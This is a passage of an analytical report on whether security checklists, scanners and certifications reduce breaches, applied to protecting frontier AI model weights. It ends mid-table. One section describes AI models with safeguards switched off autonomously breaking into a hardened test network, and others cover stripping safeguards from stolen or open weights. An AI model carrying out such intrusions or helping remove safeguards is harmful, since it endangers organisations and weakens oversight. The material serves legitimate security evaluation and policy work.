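All of these results depend on firms having the controls they claim to have. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the quarterly scans that PCI DSS requires, which are one of the ways the card industry checks this. Many small merchants never have an on-site audit, so the scan is the main outside check on their security.

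The researchers built a working online shop, with no real customers or payments, and planted 35 flaws in it. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of these, and the card industry's rules required merchants to fix 26. The six flaws that no remote scan can detect concerned how the shop stored data internally.

They then hired six commercial scanning services, four of them approved by the industry's standards council. For each service, they fixed only what it told them to fix and ordered new scans until the shop passed, then counted the remaining flaws. Two of the approved services used the same scanning system and got identical results.

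| Scanning service | Approved by the council | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. The scanners missed some of these flaws, which is understandable because some types are hard to detect from outside. But the services also passed the shop despite flaws they had found. For example, all six detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, but only two required a repair. Under the industry's scanning guidelines, this flaw should result in automatic failure.

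The best scanner also reported a flaw that did not exist. The researchers changed the shop's code to clear the false report, as a real merchant would probably have done, but the work did not make the shop safer.

Rahaman and colleagues suggest that the scanning companies were lenient because merchants choose and pay them, and a company that fails too many merchants may lose business. The standards council tries to counter this by testing scanners before approving them and removing some after complaints. The approved services in this study had passed such a test, so the test was either too easy or too different from a real shop.

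The researchers also ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have made them fail certification. They did not confirm that each site had a certificate, but assumed that most did because banks require it. The most common violation, on 63% of sites, was one they rated medium severity. None of the sites had left its database with the default login, one of the most dangerous faults on the list.

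Even for payment cards, checklists are harder to check than they are supposed to be. The longest self-assessment questionnaire for merchants had 340 questions. By the researchers' count, a scanner could verify the answers to 31 of them, or about 9%. The rest depended on the merchant's word or on a human auditor. The study did not test on-site audits, which cover more and may work better.

Frontier developers would probably get human auditors rather than a cheap scan, but they also tend to choose and pay their auditors. A regulator could test those auditors in the same way, by planting flaws in a mock research network and accrediting only the firms that found most of them. Such a test would be more practical with a few developers than with millions of shops, but it would still measure only how well auditors find flaws that the testers thought of.

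### A hardened network and a $168 attack

The studies of standards and scanners date from 2020 or earlier, when a difficult attack on a company network needed skilled people. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that this is changing. AISI had two OpenAI models attack Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, and both succeeded without human help in every completed run.

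The network represented a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, which is closer to an AI developer than a shop is. It had separate areas for corporate, management and research systems, dedicated machines for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security software on its computers. AISI built it with a security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no deliberate route in. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area.

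Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours and cost about $50.

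Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the models can usually break into this network. If the true success rate were only 78%, such a streak would happen about 5% of the time. But all the runs were against the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the models would break into others.

Several test conditions made the attack easier. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

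- AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe what the public versions will do for a customer.
- Nobody was defending the network. The security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the intrusion.
- A configuration mistake gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

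The lack of defenders is probably the most important difference from a frontier developer, which should have staff watching its network around the clock. However, The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two exercises in which US government teams gained broad control of an organisation's network. Only one of the two organisations detected and contained the first intrusion.

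Other conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack. The network was small and had no real users or old equipment, both of which often give attackers a way in. AISI also thought that better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. But the models still have limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges and none in the hardest category.

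### Lists based on what attacks cost

RAND's weakest attacker, OC1, has a budget of $1,000, which would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. When RAND's experts scored attacks in 2024, they could assume that someone with so little money also had little skill. That assumption may not hold for an attacker who can rent or copy a capable model.

AI could move controls to lower levels of the list by making attacks easier. Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws scored 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so under RAND's rule the defences against this attack begin at SL2. If AI raised the OC1 score to 2, they would begin at SL1. A developer could then meet every requirement in the old SL1 benchmark and still be unprotected against an attack that an amateur could carry out.

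Falling costs can also undo a defence that works by making attacks unprofitable. In Böhme and Moore's example, the defender blocks the 11 cheapest of 25 attacks, and each of the other 14 costs more than the $25,000 an attacker would gain. If AI halved the cost of every attack, the most expensive would cost $19,500, so an attacker could profit from any of the 14 that the defender had left open.

The $168 figure leaves out what a real attacker would spend to reach the network, avoid any defenders and get a model without working safeguards. Open-weight models are one source, since anyone can download and modify their weights. In 2025 tests, AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. It later measured a smaller gap, but warned that open models might not match the most recent advances as quickly. An attacker could also steal the weights of a model like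 GPT-6.2 Astra and remove its safeguards, so one successful theft could make the next one cheaper.

Even specialists have trouble predicting how quickly these costs will fall. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them in 2026. AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy range, and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." In response to the result, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A company can do that in weeks, but when Stevens's group reported its concerns, the next revision of the grid rules was years away.

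Some controls should be less sensitive to the price of hacking. A hardware cap on outbound data slows copying however skilled the attacker is, provided the hardware itself is secure. The cost of software attacks also has little effect on guards and interlocking doors. AISI did not test controls like these, because its models only had to take over the research systems, not move a very large file out. A regulator could review the software controls after each major model release by running the new model against a network that met the current list, this time with defenders and a file of dummy weights to steal.

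## Field data on security controls and incidents

Field data record what happened when real attackers chose the targets and methods, whereas in controlled tests researchers choose the attacks. The data come mostly from surveys, insurance claims and breach notices, so they cover only incidents that firms noticed, nearly all of them at ordinary companies and hospitals. They suggest that firms with more controls have fewer incidents, but that much depends on how well firms run those controls.

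### Why better-defended firms report more attacks

Simple comparisons often make security measures look harmful. Woods and Böhme show that crude statistics can link higher security spending, and even installing updates, to more compromise. One reason is that firms often buy security after an attack, so a later survey finds both the attack and the new controls. Another is that firms with more to steal attract more attackers and also spend more on defence.

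Suppose a control cuts a bank's yearly chance of an incident from 60% to 40%, and a bakery's from 20% to 10%. Suppose also that 90 of 100 banks have the control, but only 10 of 100 bakeries do. Among the 100 firms with the control, 37 have an incident (36 banks and one bakery). Among the 100 without it, 24 do (six banks and 18 bakeries). Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the control causes incidents.

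Researchers can fix this by comparing banks with banks. The timing problem is harder, because surveys rarely record when a firm installed each control.

### Six basic controls in Israel

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, addresses timing in data from an Israeli government survey. The survey covered private firms with more than ten employees, outside finance, health, education and agriculture. Firms had to take part, and 2,020 of the 2,500 selected responded. They reported which of 20 controls they had and whether they had needed to handle a cyber attack in the previous 12 months.

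The researchers chose six controls that are fairly easy to put in place: a strong password policy, regular updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software that the vendor still supports, and encryption. Before they corrected for timing, firms with all six were about 10 percentage points more likely to report an attack than similar firms without them.

To correct for it, they used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a firm more likely to have the controls but is otherwise unrelated to its chance of an attack. A lottery that gave free controls to random firms would be ideal, because researchers could compare the winners with the losers even if some losers bought controls after an attack.

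There was no lottery in Israel, so Gandal and colleagues used firms' answers to another survey question, on whether they had fully implemented guidance that the National Cyber Directorate published in June 2017. The attacks in the survey happened in 2019 or later, so a firm that followed the guidance promptly had time to install controls before them. The analysis includes only the 993 firms that knew about the guidance, of which 384 said they had fully implemented it.

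After adjustment for size, industry and internet use, those 384 firms were about 15 percentage points more likely than the others to have all six controls. The results imply that they were also about 6 points less likely to report an attack. The method assumes that the extra controls explain that whole difference, so the reduction must come entirely from the additional 15 firms in every hundred that have all six. Dividing 5.8 points by 0.154 gives a drop of about 38 points in each of those firms' chance of reporting an attack.

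For the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenue, sell online and use cloud services, the six controls cut the modelled chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. This reduction is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.09), and its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 81 percentage points to a rise of about 5.

The model also subtracts the same 38 percentage points for every firm. A firm with none of the model's risk factors starts at 26%, so the six controls would take it to an impossible minus 12%. The effect must therefore be smaller for low-risk firms. In a second version of the analysis, which counts all the controls, having 18 of the 20 instead of 13 cut the riskiest firms' chance from 81% to 58%. A different statistical model that cannot produce negative chances gave a drop from 76% to 58%.

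The instrument's main weakness is that firms were not assigned to the guidance at random. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, since few firms would literally follow every instruction in a document of more than 140 pages. But a vigilant firm probably also reads its alerts and closes old accounts. If those habits prevent incidents, the method wrongly credits the six controls with the benefit. The raw incident rates are consistent with this concern:

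| Firms | Fully implemented the guidance | Implemented it partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| With all six basic controls | 47% | 65% |
| Without all six | 38% | 41% |

Among firms with all six controls, those that had fully implemented the guidance were much less likely to report an incident. Gandal and colleagues attribute this to timing, since many of the other firms may have bought their controls after an attack. Another possible explanation is that the same controls work better in vigilant firms, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two.

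Gandal and colleagues concede that some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an attack, which would make the controls look less effective than they are. They therefore think the true effect is probably larger than their estimate. But firms that implemented the guidance may also have been more vigilant in ways the study didn't measure, which would inflate the estimate, so it is hard to say whether 38 points is too high or too low.

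The survey also counted attempted breaches as incidents, along with successful ones. Only about 10% of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm, though many may have found the harm hard to estimate. The 42% is therefore the chance that a firm's staff had to deal with an attack, whether or not it succeeded. Better monitoring could raise this figure, because firms can only report attempts they notice. The survey did not identify the attackers.

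### Which controls go with fewer insurance claims

Gandal and colleagues measured the controls as a group and drew no conclusions about individual ones. A legislator writing a checklist would need to know which controls matter most. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies to find out, including the Israeli one. Eleven came from industry, mainly insurers and brokers, and seven from academia. All linked controls at real organisations to outcomes such as insurance claims, ransomware or infected computers.

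Reducing the attack surface, the number of places where an attacker can try to get in, ranked first, and fast patching ranked second. Some of the clearest figures come from the insurance broker Marsh, which compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. For each control, Marsh divided the chance of a claim among firms that answered "no" by the chance among firms that answered "yes".

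| Control | Marsh's ratio | Chance of a claim, compared with firms without the control |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down risky features) | 5.58 | 82% lower |
| Limits on powerful accounts | 2.92 | 66% lower |
| Monitoring of individual computers | 2.23 | 55% lower |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% lower |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% lower |
| Two-factor login | 1.44 | 31% lower |

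These ratios do not show how much each control would help a firm that adopted it, because Marsh tested each control separately and a firm that hardens its systems probably also has a better security team. The same problem appears in another study in the review, where 69% of ransomware victims with two-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Two-factor login does not restore encrypted files, so the difference probably comes from better preparation overall.

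The evidence on patching has a similar limitation but is more consistent. Patching speed was the second-best predictor of claims in two studies that used outside scans of firms' networks. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim, and that those running software that its vendor no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to file one.

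Size limits what any control can achieve. In a study of companies that host websites, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Unlike a web host, which cannot cut its number of customers to become safer, a frontier developer can cut the number of machines and people that can reach its weights. The SL5 draft's weight enclaves are an extreme way to reduce that access, but the review has no data on anything like them.

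Some of the largest differences were between products rather than types of control. Firms with exposed devices from Fortinet, which sells virtual private networks (VPNs) for remote access, were three times as likely to file a claim. Firms running software from another supplier, PulseSecure, were 2.6 times as likely to suffer ransomware. A checklist that only required a VPN would treat these products the same as safer ones. But regulators would have trouble acting on the figures, because firms that bought a product may differ in other ways from those that did not.

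The review contains the least evidence about the controls that are most important for protecting model weights. Researchers can scan a firm's public web and mail servers from outside, but they need the firm's cooperation to study its internal controls. Woods and Seymour therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from a lack of findings about a control. A legislator should not drop background checks or limits on outbound data from a list of controls just because insurers have no figures for them.

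### Two-factor login on accounts and across organisations

Two-factor login has the most puzzling results. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. At Google, login prompts on a user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Yet among the eleven controls Marsh tested, two-factor login had the weakest association with fewer claims.

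The studies measured different things, and the fact that Microsoft's and Google's figures come from tests of their own products probably explains little of the gap. Stopping an attacker from logging in to an account protects that account, but the organisation is safe only if the attacker also cannot get in through any other account, unpatched server or supplier. A developer that protected 990 of its 1,000 accounts could truthfully report 99% coverage, and an attacker would need to find only one of the other ten.

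Scott Stransky, who heads Marsh's cyber risk research, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies put multi-factor authentication (MFA) on only some systems "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA." Marsh found that MFA worked only when firms applied it to every route to critical and sensitive data, including remote access and administrator accounts.

Marsh's large clients may also attract stronger attackers, which could explain some of the gap. For a frontier developer, Google's 76% is a better guide than its 94%, but it still describes single attempts. If each targeted attempt has an independent 24% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten employees has a 94% chance of getting into at least one account. Real attempts are not independent, since a company may warn its staff after the first, but a control that blocks most attempts on each account can still leave a large organisation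 exposed.

In later Marsh data, reported by TechIntelPro, firms with phishing-resistant two-factor login were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with the standard kind. This suggests that the hardware keys in RAND's benchmarks would help ordinary firms modestly, but they could help more at a developer whose attackers are good at phishing.

### Whether these findings count against mandates

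Woods and Seymour conclude that policies that "mandate specific controls are unlikely to result in risk reduction". Their main reason is that how a firm runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. For example, every firm in a study might answer "yes" when asked if it installs patches, but how soon it installs them depends on how quickly its administrators respond.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence. The studies compare firms that have a control with firms that do not, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a government orders firms to adopt it. The lack of evidence for mandates also doesn't show that they would fail. Two-factor login costs so little that even the 31% would be worth having if most of it were a real effect.

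The Israeli result also counts against the conclusion, since it links six specific controls to a large drop in incidents. Both findings can be right if the controls work as a set and the firm maintains them. Two of the six, regular updates and supported software, are also among the practices that Woods and Seymour found most closely linked to fewer incidents. The Israeli estimate is based on firms that chose to follow the guidance. Even if it is correct, a mandate would probably achieve less than the 38-point drop, because firms that installed the same controls only to comply with a law might maintain them less carefully.

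Some disagreement remains over whether a regulator can require firms to operate a control properly as well as adopt it. Woods and Seymour do not rule out mandates that steer firms towards secure processes and outcomes. They object to a fixed deadline for every patch, because attackers never exploit about 95% of known flaws, and they praise CISA's catalogue of the flaws that attackers do exploit. CISA's new formula for patching deadlines accounts for known exploitation, which addresses much of their objection.

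The wording of each checklist item therefore matters a lot. "Use two-factor login" would allow the partial coverage that Stransky described. A stricter item could require a hardware key on every account that can read the weights, and a monthly test of whether anyone can log in without one. That is still a specific control, but an auditor could check how the company runs it.

A mandate can also help only where firms' controls are missing or incomplete. The Israeli firms already had 15 of the 20 controls on average. Frontier developers probably have all six basic controls in some form, so a law requiring them would make little difference unless it also eliminated exceptions to them.

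### Symbolic adoption in American hospitals

Putting a control on a few systems so that a company can say it has it is close to what organisational researchers call symbolic adoption. This means taking up a practice to satisfy outsiders without making it part of how the organisation works. A hospital might, for example, buy an access system but never connect it to its other systems or train its staff to use it. Substantive adoption means building the practice into daily routines.

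In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues looked for the two kinds of adoption in data on more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They measured each hospital's security investment by counting how many of ten technologies it had, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers. They matched these counts with 938 breaches from public records. The breaches included accidents, misuse by employees and hacking. Some attackers were after patient data, and the records do not give the motives of the others.

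Across all the hospitals, more security technology was associated with more breaches, and the link grew slightly stronger over time. The researchers had expected the reverse. They tested whether breaches were prompting the purchases by comparing investment in one year with breaches in later years, and the results barely changed. They proposed that publicity about new security products might attract hackers, or that buying many products might suggest to them that a hospital holds valuable data.

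They then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach rates changed. In the group they called symbolic adopters, the link between security technology and breaches grew stronger over time. Among the substantive adopters, the likelihood of a breach rose in the first year and then levelled off, so substantive adoption appeared to stop the rise but not reverse it.

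The labels "symbolic" and "substantive" need caution, because nobody visited the hospitals to see how they used their technology. The model formed the groups from breach histories, so a worse breach record in one group is to be expected. The labels do have some independent support, because the researchers had predicted which kinds of hospitals would be symbolic adopters, and six of their seven predictions held. For example, older, smaller, for-profit and faith-based hospitals were more likely to be symbolic adopters. The prediction that failed was for teaching hospitals, which were more likely to be substantive adopters.

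The symbolic group must also have been small. By 2013, its estimated chance of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's. Only about 2% of all hospitals had a breach that year, so the symbolic group could have included at most about 5% of hospitals.

The study is therefore suggestive evidence that the same technology protects some organisations better than others, but it can't be used to estimate how often firms adopt controls for show. Its profile of symbolic adopters also doesn't help much in classifying frontier developers, which are mostly for-profit, like the symbolic adopters, but young and quick to take up new technology, like the substantive adopters. A regulator would learn more by checking whether anyone at a developer acts on the alerts its monitoring tools produce.

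*Where is IT in Information Security?* similarly found, from eight years of data on 260 US-listed firms, that investing in security measures alone may not prevent breaches and that firms also need greater awareness of security. But according to Gandal and colleagues, the study measured awareness by counting security terms in firms' regulatory filings. Firms can easily add such terms to impress investors, which would itself be a kind of symbolic adoption.

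### Investing before a breach

Another study of hospitals found that timing matters. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, separated proactive investments, which hospitals made before a breach, from reactive ones, which they made afterwards. The data covered 2,386 organisations over five years, according to Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*

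When Kwon and Johnson valued controls in money, each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower. Reactive investment made no measurable difference. Hospitals that invest early may also be better managed, which could explain their lower failure rate, just as vigilance could explain the result in the Israeli survey. Kwon and Johnson included a statistical correction for this, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

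Their results are also relevant to Böhme and Moore's model, in which an uncertain defender does best to wait for attacks and then fix what failed. The hospitals that spent money after a breach did not measurably reduce their later failures.

Hospitals under legal pressure had a lower failure rate overall, but each extra unit of proactive investment cut their rate by only about 1% instead of 4%. They may have spent the money on satisfying the rules instead of on their own worst weaknesses, or the law may already have brought the easiest improvements; the analysis doesn't settle which. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary of the study, adds that investments had a smaller effect on internal failures than on external ones. This is worrying for frontier developers, given RAND's concern about insiders.

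The two hospital studies also counted breaches differently. For 2005 to 2010, Kwon and Johnson identified 234 hospitals with at least one breach, while Angst and colleagues identified 515 from the same databases. The main reason appears to be that Angst's group counted a breach at a parent company as a breach at all its hospitals. This makes sense if the hospitals share patient records, but it means many of their 938 breaches were not separate events. Both studies also missed breaches that nobody discovered, and Angst's group cite an estimate that these could be nine in ten of all breaches.

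### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

All of these datasets predate the spread of AI agents that can carry out attacks. The best recent evidence on whether ordinary controls still work comes from the UK's NCSC, which helps organisations respond to incidents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has seen an increase since September in attacks that use AI agents with hacking tools. The agency attributes this largely to the wide availability of the tools, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

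The NCSC wrote on 24 November that "nearly everything" it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run, but they had no capability that a typical attacker lacked. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, similarly blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long.

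According to the NCSC, an AI agent can take just minutes to find a forgotten key or unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Partial coverage was always risky, but it gave firms some protection when attackers had to search by hand. If a developer has two-factor login on 990 of 1,000 accounts, attackers will now probably find the other ten much sooner.

The NCSC's statement is an expert judgement about cases, not a measurement of how often good practice works. As with the investigation that led to Cyber Essentials, the attackers might have tried something else if good practice had blocked them. The agency also cannot count attacks that nobody noticed, so its sample would not include an intruder who copied model weights undetected. It described the current tools as noisy and easy to detect, but warned that future ones might be designed with more emphasis on stealth.

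The attackers in that sample were not all common criminals, though. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the tool that the NCSC saw most often. Good practice may therefore stop some state-sponsored operations, at least when the attackers rely on widely available tools. This conclusion does not extend to an intelligence service willing to spend years and large sums on one developer, because it could use unknown software flaws or recruit an employee.

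The NCSC's assessment may also soon be out of date. In December, after AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest test network, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This warning is compatible with the November statement, which describes attacks that had already happened, mostly with cheap models, whereas AISI tested a stronger model with its safeguards switched off. If attackers gain access to models that strong, good practice could prevent a smaller share of attacks, even at firms that maintain every control well.

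## Studies of certification and regulation

Field data on security controls mostly describe controls that firms chose to install. A legislator needs to know what happens when a law or a customer requires controls, and whether a checklist works better than a duty to manage risk. A few studies come closer to answering these questions by comparing industries under different laws, firms before and after a new rule, or certified firms with uncertified ones. They mostly measure insurance claims and reported leaks of personal data, so they cover lost laptops and ordinary crime much better than espionage.

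### Two kinds of law on consumer data

*The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) compared two groups of American organisations. Healthcare and financial organisations had been subject to federal security rules since the early 2000s, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Both sets of rules, which the industries helped to shape, are management-based, meaning that they require an organisation to assess its risks and write a security plan. Most other sectors had no such duty.

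From 2003, states also passed laws requiring organisations in all sectors to tell people when their personal data had leaked. Thaw classes these laws as "directive", although they do not order anyone to install a control. In practice they work much like a checklist whose only item is encryption, because they exempt encrypted data and a company that encrypts everything never has to send an embarrassing notice.

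After the state laws spread, healthcare and finance were under both kinds of rule, and the other sectors only under the state laws. Thaw used a volunteer-compiled database to count 2,107 publicly known breaches from 2000 to 2010. Reports were rare until about mid-2004, rose as organisations learned that they had to report, and fell after about mid-2008. Thaw assumed that everyone was reporting by then, and fitted a straight line to each group's breaches from then on.

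| | Healthcare and finance | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force after mid-2008 | Federal management-based rules and state notification laws | State notification laws |
| Breaches, 2000–2010 | 810 | 1,297 |
| Monthly change in the number of breaches after mid-2008 | −0.15 | −0.59 |
| p-value of that change | 0.12 | 0.00002 |

Breaches fell almost four times as fast in the other sectors as in healthcare and finance, but Thaw interprets this as evidence that the federal rules worked. If both groups had the same incentives and resources, the one that improved more slowly must already have had better security and less left to fix. On this reasoning, the combination of federal rules and state laws may be up to four times as effective as the state laws alone. Thaw also concludes that the combination is more effective than management-based rules alone, because breaches in healthcare and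 finance kept falling once the state laws applied too.

The first conclusion depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with these data. A slower fall would also be expected if healthcare and financial firms had taken little notice of another law. The figure of four is a ratio of two slopes, not of breaches prevented. If months are counted from January 2000, the lines fall from about 27 breaches a month to ten in the other sectors (63%), and from about 14 to ten in healthcare and finance (28%), so the ratio in percentage terms is closer to two.

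By the end of 2010, healthcare and finance were reporting about as many breaches as all the other sectors in the data combined. This would be surprising if they were much better protected. They hold more sensitive data and may attract more attackers, but the database doesn't record failed attacks, so it can't be used to determine whether more frequent attacks explain the number of breaches.

The second conclusion is weaker. With a p-value of 0.12, the decline in healthcare and finance could easily be chance, though Thaw blames a few unusual months. Starting the line near a peak also makes a decline more likely, whatever the law's effect. No group had complete reporting under the federal rules alone, because the reporting requirement came from the state laws. Thaw acknowledges the lack of a control group and reports that moving the starting date changed the size of the gap between the two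 groups but not its direction.

The study gives some support to adding a specific requirement to a management-based rule. It has little bearing on a long list of controls, because the state laws encouraged only one, encryption, which also suits personal data better than model weights. Encryption protects the data on a lost laptop, but a developer has to decrypt its weights somewhere to run the model, and an intruder can try to copy them there.

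### How the laws changed security budgets

Thaw's interviews with security chiefs, from 2008 and 2009, suggest how the state laws worked. Five of the nine chiefs mentioned the notification laws unprompted. One, at a healthcare organisation, had encrypted 40,000 laptops very quickly. Another healthcare chief said the laws had reversed the direction of the whole security programme, to "If it moves, encrypt it." The team had been building tools and skills to stop increasingly sophisticated attacks on its network, but the money then moved to encryption.

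This account is consistent with the breach figures. The laws drew money towards preventing the incidents that organisations had to report, such as lost laptops, and away from defences against capable intruders. That shift would reduce the number of reported breaches. It could still leave a frontier developer less secure, since capable intruders are the main threat to its weights.

The encryption exemption was also easy to meet with weak encryption. One old version of Microsoft Office had a flaw that let attackers break its encryption easily, and Thaw thinks a file encrypted with it would probably still have qualified. A list that requires "encryption" without naming a standard would have the same gap.

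The security chiefs in healthcare and finance liked the flexibility of the federal rules, and one praised the government for removing exact encryption and login requirements from a draft. They may be biased, since their industries had taken part in the rulemaking. But HIPAA's flexible standard is "reasonable" security, and the best-known enforcement cases, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against companies in other sectors, involved gross failures. A security chief whose company had mediocre security could not argue that it risked a penalty, and so could not justify a bigger budget.

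The chief at one large technology company used the FTC's complaint against the retailer TJX, which described specific bad practices, as an internal list of things the company must not do. Thaw recommends giving companies more of this kind of guidance, for example by referring to NIST's technical standards.

If a frontier developer's published framework promises only "appropriate" controls, its security staff may be unable to use California's SB 53 to argue for any particular control.

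### Four regulations, before and after

*What Work?*, Grindal's 2021 dissertation, tested whether reported breaches fell after each of four American regulations. Grindal fitted one trend to the period before each rule and another to the period after it, then compared the second trend with a projection of the first. Grindal compiled the data from breach reports required by state law, and controlled for changes in reporting duties and for rules that took effect in stages.

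| Regulation | Who it covers | What it asks for | Change in breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Data Security Law | Businesses that hold state residents' personal data | A written security programme, plus named controls such as firewalls and encryption on laptops | No effect found |
| HITECH Act | Healthcare organisations and their contractors | HIPAA's duties extended to contractors, breach notices and higher penalties | No effect found |
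| FTC's case against Wyndham Hotels | One hotel group, as a warning to other companies | "Reasonable" security | No effect found |
| New York's cybersecurity rule for financial firms | Firms that the state's Department of Financial Services licenses | A risk assessment and security programme, plus named controls such as two-factor login and penetration tests | About 27 fewer in the following year |

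Specific wording was evidently not enough by itself to make a law effective. The Massachusetts law names controls, as New York's rule does, but Grindal found no effect there. New York's result therefore does not clearly favour checklists, even though its rule is more specific than HIPAA or the FTC's standard of reasonableness.

New York's rule differs from the others in several ways. It covers a single industry, whose experienced regulator can inspect firms and ultimately take away their licences. A senior officer or the board must also certify each year that the firm complies, which gives whoever signs a personal reason to check that the controls exist. Grindal thinks differences in scope, content and penalties may explain the result, but four cases are too few to separate their effects.

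The one positive result could also be due to chance. If none of the four regulations had any effect and each test had a 5% risk of a false positive, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of them appeared to work. The three null results are also uncertain, because small effects are hard to detect in noisy breach counts, and a case against one hotel group was unlikely to have a large effect. Grindal doubts that the New York result would carry over to other settings.

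The same department will house New York's new office for frontier AI. If the financial rule worked because firms feared losing their licences, the office will not be able to use the same threat, since developers do not need a licence to train a model.

### What an ISO 27001 certificate predicts

Certification also allows comparison, because some firms in an industry are certified and others are not. Øyvind Toftegaard, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), used this difference to study how ISO 27001 certification affected technical security at Norwegian electricity-grid operators. The study did not measure breaches or attacks. According to his NTNU profile page, which summarises the research, certification had a significant positive effect at small operators. The analysis was inconclusive for medium-sized operators and indicated a negative effect for large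 ones.

One plausible explanation is that a small operator may have had no organised security work before it sought the certificate, so even a basic risk assessment turned up obvious problems. A large operator probably already had a security team, and the certificate may have taken up that team's time with paperwork. But large operators with weak security may also be the ones that seek a certificate, perhaps because a customer or regulator has complained. Norway has few large grid operators, so a handful of companies could account for the negative result.

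Toftegaard's doctoral thesis recommends that regulators combine managerial and technical requirements, and adjust them to the size of the firm and to their own knowledge of the field. A frontier developer is closer to a large grid operator than to a small one because it already has specialist staff, so an ISO 27001 mandate might add little to its technical security.

The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from a research company, suggests that organisations can hold a security certificate and still have technical gaps. Its survey included 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but without Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls, which are among the most basic security controls.

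The sample is small. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Some respondents may not have known exactly what the five controls require, and some of the certificates may have covered only part of the business. But if the figure is even roughly right, many organisations have passed an audit under a risk-based framework despite a gap that a short checklist would have caught.

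Studies of how ISO 27001 certification affects share prices have produced conflicting results, and they measure investors' opinions rather than security. *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) found that unusually low returns followed certification, whereas an earlier American study it cites found the opposite.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

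The most quoted evidence for any checklist comes from insurance: holders of a Cyber Essentials certificate reportedly make 92% fewer claims than other organisations. UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the text of a ministerial speech from October 2024, cites the figure as proof that the scheme works. The figure has risen quickly:

| Where it appeared | Comparison | Reduction in claims | Claims for every 100 in the comparison group |
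|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) | Certified small and medium-sized firms | 60% | 40 |
| NCSC's annual review for 2023, as DSIT reports it | Organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate | 80% | 20 |
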